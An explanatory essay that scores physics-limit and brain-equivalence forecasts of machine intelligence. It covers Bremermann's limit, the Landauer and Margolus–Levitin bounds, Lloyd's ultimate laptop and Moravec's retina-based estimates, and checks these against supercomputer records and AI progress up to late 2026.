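# The track record of physics-limit arguments in predicting machine intelligence

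## What these forecasts claim and how to score them

Since the 1960s, people have tried to predict machine intelligence from physics and hardware. They reason that if thinking is a kind of computation, it takes some amount of computing, and engineers can measure how much computing a machine does, how fast that amount grows, and what the laws of nature allow. From these figures, it seems possible to work out when machines will match people and how far they could surpass them. Whether the figures are enough to predict this is an open question, but by December 2026 there was a good deal of history to check it against.

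Three kinds of argument run through that history, and writers often slide from one to another without noticing.

A physical ceiling is a limit that the laws of physics set on how many operations per second a machine of a given mass or power supply can perform, whatever its technology. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, derived a famous one from quantum mechanics. An argument like this includes no date, and even a correct one can be almost useless to a forecaster, because a ceiling far above any machine people plan to build rules out none of their plans.

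Brain-equivalence forecasts include dates. The forecaster estimates how much computing a machine needs to match the human brain, then extends the hardware trend to find the year it reaches that figure. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a much more elaborate version in 2020.

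People who make a hardware-wall argument often start from the same sort of estimate but conclude that chips will stop improving before they can support human-level AI. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, is the main example. Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, is harder to classify. Cannell argues that the brain already runs close to the physical limit of efficiency, a ceiling argument that affects how far machines could surpass people.

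People easily confuse a claim about physical limits with a guess about how much computing power intelligence requires. For example, "Chips are nearing physical limits, so AI will stall" mentions only the limits, but its conclusion depends mostly on the unstated guess.

### Counting operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Older forecasts use instructions, usually in millions per second (MIPS), or "calculations per second", which can be converted to FLOP/s only roughly.

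*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the V100, a graphics chip that then cost around $10,000, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached around 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A machine also needs enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move data to where the arithmetic happens, and in practice these are often tighter constraints than raw speed.

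The numbers in this subject are so uncertain that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. On an exponential trend, each factor of ten takes the same amount of time. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a tenfold gain takes about 6.6 years, and a forecaster whose estimate of the brain's computing power is off by a factor of 100 misses the date by about 13 years. This is why forecasters with very different estimates for the brain can end up predicting dates only a decade or two apart.

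### From neurons to a number

The adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. Each neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, the junctions where it connects to other neurons, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. Neurons signal by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down the cell to its synapses.

How often they fire is less certain than one might expect. Peak rates can pass 100 spikes per second, but recordings in living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and the recordings may be biased towards the busiest cells. Energy gives a useful check. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1. Multiplying gives:

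(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

Converting that to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many operations it takes to represent a spike through a synapse. The simplest assumption is one FLOP, because the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and a computer can represent that change with a single addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to account for learning and more complicated biology. This gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21.

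Carlsmith acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. Many earlier authors did the same multiplication with firing rates near 100 per second, which raises the answer by two orders of magnitude or more. The choice of how much detail to model matters far more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, which Carlsmith cites, gives estimates that span 28 orders of magnitude, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10^43 for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. The brain's anatomy doesn't determine which level of detail counts, and neuroscientists could not determine it either. Biologists have had a map of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

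Another method avoids counting parts. It involves taking a piece of the nervous system whose job machines can already do, measuring how much computing the machines use, and scaling up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. This removes the need to choose a level of detail, but the estimate then depends on whether the rest of the brain is much like the piece.

Each of these methods estimates how much computing power should be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to studying an old bridge to plan a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer. A brain-equivalence estimate can therefore be quite accurate about the brain and still be much too high as a requirement for AI.

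### The Landauer limit

One physical ceiling comes up so often that it needs stating exactly. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has an unavoidable cost in heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states; afterwards it is in one known state, whatever it was before. The bit's entropy has gone down by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since total entropy cannot fall, at least that much has to turn up in the surroundings, and at temperature T this means heat of at least

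E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the sum is (1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693, or about 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that energy gives about 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, the most that any system at body temperature with the brain's power supply can perform. Carlsmith quotes a 2016 paper by Sandberg that instead uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules as the limit at body temperature and so gets 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, more than twice as many. The lower energy figure is probably a slip, since the formula gives that value if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used in place of the natural one. The discrepancy makes little difference at this level of precision.

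The limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle get under it. A FLOP also consists of many simpler logical steps, so a count of erasures doesn't convert one-for-one into FLOP/s. Still, the ceiling is almost seven orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, which on its face leaves enormous room for machines more efficient than brains. Cannell interprets the gap very differently, and much of that dispute is about what the brain has to use energy for besides erasing bits.

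### Running a mind and training one

Everything so far concerns the computing needed to run a system, which is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Modern AI systems also have to learn, and the amount of computing used to train them is a total, measured in FLOP. Converting between the two requires specifying how long the training lasts. For example, a machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

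Training a model can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games of Go against itself to master the game. A computer as fast as the brain would not be intelligent without a trained model to run on it.

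Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware needs software, and both gave separate reasons to expect the software to come. Training makes it possible to estimate the cost of that software, because it uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Carlsmith wrote the brain report partly to supply inputs for Cotra's forecast of when somebody could afford to *train* a system comparable to a brain. Moravec and Kurzweil used a different threshold, and the two thresholds give different dates even when forecasters agree about the brain.

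### What counts as a hit

The parts of such a forecast can fail separately, so it makes sense to score them separately, with four questions. Did hardware improve as the forecaster expected? Was the requirement right, meaning the amount of computing that was supposed to be enough (or, for a hardware-wall argument, out of reach)? Was the date right? If not, did the predicted event come sooner or later?

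The two inputs need separate checks because errors in them can cancel. Someone who sets the requirement 100 times too high and also expects hardware to improve too quickly may get the date about right by luck. That method should get less credit than one that narrowly misses the date with both inputs right.

The computing requirement is the difficult part to score because it is easier to show that a figure was too high than too low. If a machine does the job with less computing than the forecaster thought necessary, the figure was too high. If machines exceed the figure and still can't do the job, the figure may have been too low, or it may have been right and the software wasn't ready. Hardware alone isn't enough to tell which.

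Physical ceilings carry no date, so they need to be scored differently. A reviewer can check the derivation, how far real machines are from the bound, and whether anyone drew a forecast from it that the physics doesn't support. A single working machine refutes a claim that something will *never* happen, but a few decades without one are only weak evidence for it.

Each forecast should be scored on its original wording, because later writers tend to blur claims about hardware with claims about machine intelligence. For example, "A $1,000 computer will match the brain's processing power by 2020" is a claim about hardware, and a person can believe it without expecting an intelligent machine that year. Forecasts for dates after December 2026 can only get a provisional score.

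### Where AI stood in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put this horizon at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored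 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). AI also helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November 2026. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026). Shane Legg gave a 65% chance to what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

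The METR trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "27 hours" is best read as roughly one to several working days.

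Whether AGI had arrived depends on the definition. Someone in 2000 who pictured it as a machine that proves famous theorems and finishes a day's programming unaided might well have said it had. But progress had been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the models still did some ordinary things badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

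That weakness may not last. Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast, was by then among those watching for AI to speed up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that progress at the AI company Anthropic had already crossed the company's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. If that acceleration compounds, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Forecasts that named the late 2020s were still unresolved in December 2026, but their outcome was much less uncertain than a year earlier.

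## Bremermann's limit and the ultimate speed of computation

By the early 1960s, programs for playing games, proving theorems and recognising patterns were all struggling because the number of possibilities to check grew far faster than the size of the problem. Faster machines could check more possibilities, but their speed might be limited. In *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass.

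The mass in Bremermann's limit includes the machine's power supply. "Processing" a bit means sending it over a channel inside the machine, for instance from the memory to the arithmetic unit. Some people who heard the figure early on thought it too imprecise and wanted sharper estimates for particular kinds of machine. Bremermann agreed that those would be useful, but thought his bound mattered because it held for every machine, serial or parallel.

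### From mass to bits per second

A machine has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it does so with energy levels. If it has total energy E and can tell two levels apart only when they differ by at least ΔE, it has E/ΔE distinguishable steps. Suppose there are 1,000 steps. A single component that ranges over all of them stores only about 10 bits, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels. Two components that split the energy equally store about 18 bits in total. The best arrangement gives each step its own component, which is either on or off, and stores 1,000 bits. The machine can therefore hold at most E/ΔE bits.

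Einstein's E = mc² fixes the most energy a machine of mass m can have. For the smallest usable step, Bremermann turned to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he wrote as ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant and Δt is the time spent measuring the energy. A machine that reads its components in time Δt therefore needs steps of at least h/Δt, and can read at most mc²Δt/h bits. Dividing by the time gives the rate:

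bits per second ≤ mc²/h

For one kilogram, mc² is 8.99 × 10^16 joules. Dividing by 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds gives 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, the figure now usually called Bremermann's limit.

Bremermann's printed figure is equivalent to 2 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, almost 50% higher than the unrounded value. Working in grams and centimetres, he rounded c² up from 9 × 10^20 to 10^21, which gave about 1.5 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, and then rounded that up to 2 × 10^47. Rounding up does no harm here because the figure is an upper bound.

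### A computer the size of the Earth

To show what the limit meant, Bremermann imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed. He put the mass at just under 6 × 10^27 grams and the age at up to 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds:

(2 × 10^47) × (6 × 10^27) × (3 × 10^17) ≈ 4 × 10^92 bits

Bremermann rounded this to 10^93. With the unrounded constant and the modern estimate of the Earth's age, 4.5 billion years, the figure is about 10^92. The computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2015) point out in *Transcomputational Problems* that even replacing the Earth with the whole known universe adds less than 30 to the exponent.

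The number of possibilities in a search problem easily exceeds these totals. Bremermann cited an estimate by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A 100 × 100 grid of black or white cells, much coarser than a television image, has 2^10,000 possible patterns, or about 10^3000. Bremermann concluded that problems with so many possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity", and that researchers would need refinements, tricks and ingenuity instead.

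Bremermann ended the paper by writing that "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be", but he limited the remark to cases where "we are concerned with problems in principle". Just before it, he wrote that faster computers would be a great help and that "we will need them". Without this context, the remark is easily mistaken for a very bad prediction, because he put the switching rates of the computers of 1962 at up to a billion per second, and the V100 chip already performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second.

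He probably meant that the gap between a 1962 computer and the best possible one hardly matters for a search that tries every combination. Suppose a program has to find the best setting of n yes-or-no variables by trying all 2^n combinations. A machine that tests a million combinations per second can handle about 45 variables in a year. The Earth-sized computer, at one bit per combination, can handle about 309. That is a gain of only a few hundred variables, and the little black-and-white picture has 10,000.

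Bremermann was right that the field needed better methods, and he spent the rest of the paper looking for one. His model was biological evolution, which had found good designs among at least 2^10,000 combinations of genes. With a programmer, S. Salaff, he tried to solve equations by making small random changes and keeping the improvements. The programs got stuck at points where no single change helped, though changing two variables at once might have. They then tried "mating" the stuck solutions to produce new starting points. This worked on small optimisation problems with up to four variables, but broke down at eight.

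### Why the limit did not stop Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of his conclusion. A full-sized board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. A little over 1% of them are legal, leaving roughly 2 × 10^170 positions. Listing these at one bit each would take about 2 × 10^77 Earth-sized computers, each running for the age of the Earth. If playing Go well required going through all these positions, no machine could ever do it.

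DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate which side was winning, so it could look at a small number of likely continuations and judge the resulting positions without playing every game to the end. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, examined only roughly 10^12 positions in all its training games, at about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. That is less than one in 10^158 of the positions that exist.

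AlphaGo did not break Bremermann's limit, since its computers processed a minute fraction of the bits that the limit allows. The limit restricts how much processing a machine can do. Inferring a limit on skill from this requires assuming that skill depends on checking every possibility, and in Go it doesn't. Good positions resemble one another, so a network trained on some of them can judge others it has never seen. To beat a champion, a program only has to play better than a person who can't check every position either. Nobody knows how far AlphaGo was from perfect play.

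Lipton and Regan describe the general ways around the limit. A better algorithm may exist, as it does for testing whether a large number is prime, which is hopeless by brute force but quick with modern methods. An approximate answer may be good enough, or the cases that matter in practice may have special structure. The Go programs relied on the last two, though Lipton and Regan don't discuss Go. Such a way isn't guaranteed to exist for every problem. Lipton and Regan cite Larry Stockmeyer's proof that, for a certain class of logical formulas, any fixed circuit that can decide all of them needs more logic gates than there are atoms in the observable universe, even though each formula fits in eight lines of text.

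Chess, Bremermann's own example, supports his conclusion less well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while examining around 200 million positions per second. It used plenty of chess knowledge and skipped bad lines, so its search wasn't exhaustive, but much of its strength came from speed. AlphaGo's training would also have been infeasible on the computers of 1962. Bremermann was right about exhaustive search, but his limit doesn't indicate how much speed helps once a program has a decent method. In practice, speed has helped enormously.

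### Objections to the derivation

Bremermann called his result a conjecture and admitted that his argument didn't go into every complication. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the validity of his treatment as "largely disputed".

The main trouble with Bremermann's argument is its use of the uncertainty principle. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the relation between energy and time limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to move into an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. The relation does not mean that an accurate measurement of energy has to take a long time, a reading that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted.

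Bremermann restated the limit in 1967 and 1982. In their 1990 review, *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bekenstein and Schiffer give his final version as (E/h) log2(1 + 4π) bits per second, nearly four times the original. It relies on Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry, and treats the uncertainty principle as the source of the noise. Critics objected that a quantum limit can't safely be derived from Shannon's formula, which is classical, and that the link between the noise and the uncertainty principle was unclear.

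### What later theorems repaired

Correcting the uncertainty relation isn't enough by itself, because a system with a low average energy can still have an enormous energy spread if it has a small chance of being at a very high energy. A rule that depends only on the spread would put no limit on how fast such a system could change at a fixed average energy.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed this loophole by proving a limit that depends on the average energy E, measured from the system's lowest possible energy. The time needed to reach an orthogonal state is at least

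t ≥ h/4E

The proof takes only a few lines. Write the state as a combination of energy levels E_n with probabilities p_n. Its overlap with the starting state after time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(-iE_n t/ħ), where ħ = h/2π

and the two states are orthogonal when S = 0. The real part of S is a sum of cosines. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), and applying this to every term gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

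When S is zero, both its real and imaginary parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so t ≥ h/4E.

A system split evenly between the energies 0 and 2E reaches this limit exactly, flipping back and forth 4E/h times per second. A system that runs through a long series of different states can go at most half as fast, at 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 states per second for each joule. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) describe how the limit set by the energy spread and the limit set by the average energy coincide when the spread equals the average.

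Jacob Bekenstein approached the problem from black holes. If ordinary objects could hold unlimited entropy, dropping one into a black hole could break the second law of thermodynamics. To prevent this, Bekenstein proposed a limit on the information that fits inside a sphere of radius R with total energy E:

bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound limits a kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. It also leads to a limit on how quickly information can be moved. Because nothing travels faster than light, an object of radius R takes at least R/c to pass a given point. Dividing the maximum number of bits by that time cancels R and gives a rate proportional to energy, as in Bremermann's formula, but 57 times larger. The argument covers only information physically carried from place to place.

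Bekenstein and Schiffer then derived a much tighter limit for signals directly from quantum theory, without using Shannon's classical formula or black holes. It applies to signals that contain at least one quantum of energy, so that the receiver can detect them. For the energy equivalent of one kilogram, the limit is 1.9 × 10^50 bits per second, close to the 2 × 10^50 that Bremermann had published. The match is partly luck, because he had rounded so much, but he had the right form and the right order of magnitude. Deffner (2019), in *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, derived limits of the same type from the quantum speed limit and a standard inequality about entropy.

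The different versions are easier to compare for one kilogram, with all of its mass counted as usable energy:

| Limit | What it counts | Formula | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit, 1962 | Bits sent inside the machine | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 |
| Bremermann's final version | Bits sent through a channel | (mc²/h) log2(1 + 4π) | 5.1 × 10^50 |
| Bekenstein bound plus the speed of light | Bits carried past a point | 2πmc²/(ħ ln 2) | 7.7 × 10^51 |
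| Quantum limit on signals | Bits sent in a signal | 0.228 mc²/ħ | 1.9 × 10^50 |
| Margolus–Levitin, long series | Distinct states | 2mc²/h | 2.7 × 10^50 |
| Margolus–Levitin, two states | Flips between states | 4mc²/h | 5.4 × 10^50 |

To derive a limit on computers from these theorems, people usually assume that each step of a computation needs a new orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that it doesn't. Jordan's hypothetical quantum computer spreads its state over many steps of the calculation at once, like a long wave moving along a track. The state passes through only about three orthogonal states between start and finish, however many steps the calculation has. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows with the length of the calculation, without an upper limit.

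This does not contradict the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but it means that energy alone does not limit computing speed. Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed, and expects a limit to return with further physical assumptions about how densely a machine can pack its components, for example, or how fast signals travel between them. It is not known whether the scheme could tolerate noise and imperfect parts. Bremermann's colleague W. W. Bledsoe had combined density and signal speed with the 1962 conjecture early on, and found that no computer built from materials found on Earth could fetch a bit from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds.

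A real computer may never get near the limit. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through a series of orthogonal states.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do at the physical limits of speed and memory. It would perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates wouldn't raise this total, because each gate would run proportionally slower.

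Energy limits the speed of Lloyd's laptop, and entropy limits its memory to about 2 × 10^31 bits. To use all of that memory, the machine would have to convert its entire mass into energy, heating its contents to roughly 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares this state to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times per second, or about 10^10 times while light crosses the machine, so most of the work would therefore have to happen in parallel. Removing errors as radiation would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

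Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would leave the speed unchanged and allow the bits to work in sequence, but the memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly the Bekenstein bound at that radius. The litre-sized version holds over a hundred trillion times more. People sometimes confuse the two figures. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives the ultimate laptop a capacity of 10^17 bits, which is the black-hole figure rounded up.

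Lloyd also gave a lower estimate for a computer whose matter is not converted to energy. A kilogram of matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and the ordinary electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the machine could manage about 10^40 operations per second. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is 25 orders of magnitude lower. Even if each FLOP took a million logical operations, the gap would still be 19 orders of magnitude. Engineers run into limits on power and heat long before they get near 10^40 operations per second.

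## Moravec's forecasts from the retina and falling computer prices

A limit 25 orders of magnitude above the brain does not indicate when machines will match people. Hans Moravec took up that question after seeing how slowly computers processed images. As a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on a robot that found its way with a camera. His laboratory's PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed hours to match the views from two eyes. People do far more than that every tenth of a second. Moravec decided that AI was failing mainly because its computers were too slow, and he spent the next 25 years estimating how much faster they needed to be and when they would reach that speed.

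### The millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with early attempts at flight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines struggled, and the finer points of aerodynamics were easier to learn once an aircraft was flying.

Moravec estimated the shortfall in two ways, one of which started from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles around ten images per second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges. That comes to 10,000 operations per second, each on a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided this figure by ten, because a program needn't apply every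 operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec based his other estimate on how fast the brain's state could change, regardless of what the brain does. If 40 billion neurons can each switch between firing and not firing once per millisecond, the brain generates up to 4 × 10^13 bits per second, compared with at most 10^7 for the PDP-10. The ratio is about four million, but the estimate was rough enough that he was content to call it a million.

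Moravec also compared the brain and the PDP-10 with the thermodynamic minimum. He used kT per bit, which is the Landauer limit without its factor of ln 2, and assumed the brain used 40 watts, twice the modern figure. By this measure, the brain was about 10^-8 as efficient as physics allows, and the PDP-10 about 10^-18. But a standard electronic logic gate was only about a hundred times less efficient than a neuron, and newer designs had already caught up with neurons. He saw no physical barrier to a machine as capable as a brain, and thought the obstacle was price.

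Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and Moravec expected the new microprocessors to speed this up, cutting prices a thousandfold over the next ten years. A thousand dollars already bought a computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He estimated that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, "putting human equivalence within reach". In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a version for the science-fiction magazine Analog, Moravec (1978) again expected the gap to close within ten years.

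John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought Moravec was wrong to treat computing power as the bottleneck. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He suspected that existing computers would be enough if somebody programmed them well enough. His strongest argument used Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds (about two days). Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate slow but human-quality vision on a single picture.

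There was no such demonstration. Moravec's partial answer was that slow computers also slow the search for better programs, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can't try many ideas.

### From the retina to the brain

Nobody had started a crash programme by the mid-1980s, and Moravec redid his calculations for his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of his predicted dates, describes how he scaled up from the retina this time.

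Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation in full. The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. It does more than pass on a raw picture. Each of the million fibres leaving it carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating how the light there differs from its surroundings or has changed over time. The retina therefore makes about a million edge and motion detections, and repeats them about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, which gives

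10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. To get from the retina to the brain, Moravec compared their volumes. He put the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

In 1988 Moravec had used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

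The weak step is the scaling from retina to brain. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000, which would give 10^12 instructions per second. The volumes are also doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Even a full square centimetre of that thickness would make the brain only 30,000 times as large, and a real human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. Using that area reduces the ratio to below 3,000 and the estimate for the brain to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second.

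Anders Sandberg raised a more basic objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same space. He made a rough estimate of 10^16 signals per second between groups of cortical neurons, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the burden of tissue on an animal depends on its volume, so evolution should get about as much computing as it can from each cubic millimetre, whatever the size of the cells. He accepted that the retina is untypical and that his estimate could be too high or too low as a result. Evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into the retina because vision matters so much, or the need to stay transparent may have limited how much it could do.

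The method has one advantage over counting neurons. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, complained that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the complicated structures inside them. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his comparison already included anything inside its cells that affects the output. His estimate allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate it. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without copying them.

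Both of Moravec's published totals are near the bottom of the range Carlsmith later gave, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. That is a respectable result for a method with so many uncertain steps.

### Chess as a check

Moravec looked for independent support in chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second would have taken a general-purpose machine of about 3 million MIPS:

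(2 × 10^8) × (1.6 × 10^4) ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions per second

Deep Blue had about 1/30 of the computing power Moravec estimated for the human brain. Brains didn't evolve for chess, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the game with an efficiency of 1/30. A machine with 1/30 of a brain's computing power should then play about as well as Kasparov, which matches how Deep Blue played.

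Nobody had measured the 1/30 efficiency. Moravec got it by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate and then judged the result reasonable. His 1988 estimate would have given an efficiency of about a third, and Sandberg's figure would have given 1/3,000. It's hard to say why 1/3,000 would be less plausible than 1/30.

The ratio also depends on the software. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. If the same saving applied to Deep Blue, Kasparov's efficiency would drop from 1/30 to 1/1,500. The chess comparison shows that Moravec's estimate isn't absurd, but it can't distinguish 10^13 from 10^16.

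### What the supercomputer records show

In a passage from *Mind Children* that Christiano quotes, Moravec predicted that if prices kept falling at the same pace, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030.

Yudkowsky dates the supercomputer to 2008 and says that Moravec "just about nailed this part", but it came five years earlier. In 2003, a team at Virginia Tech assembled 1,100 Apple Power Macs into a machine called System X, with help from student volunteers. That November, TOP500 (2003), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, listed it at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s on the standard test. Nystrom's *Great X-pectations* gives its price as $5.2 million. Two other machines had already passed 10 trillion FLOP/s, but they had cost over $200 million each. System X reached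 Moravec's milestone more than six years before his deadline, at about half the price he had forecast.

A supercomputer's score on a standard test can overstate how fast it runs other programs. Moravec once spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. But a margin of six years is easily large enough to allow for that kind of overstatement.

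Moravec's forecast for personal computers also came true early. By 2020, the 10^13 calculations per second that *Mind Children* called for cost about $1,000 at the price of a V100, counting only the chip. The 1998 paper raised the requirement to 10^14 and still expected home computers to reach it before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card released in 2025, exceeds that figure at the reduced precision that AI programs commonly use.

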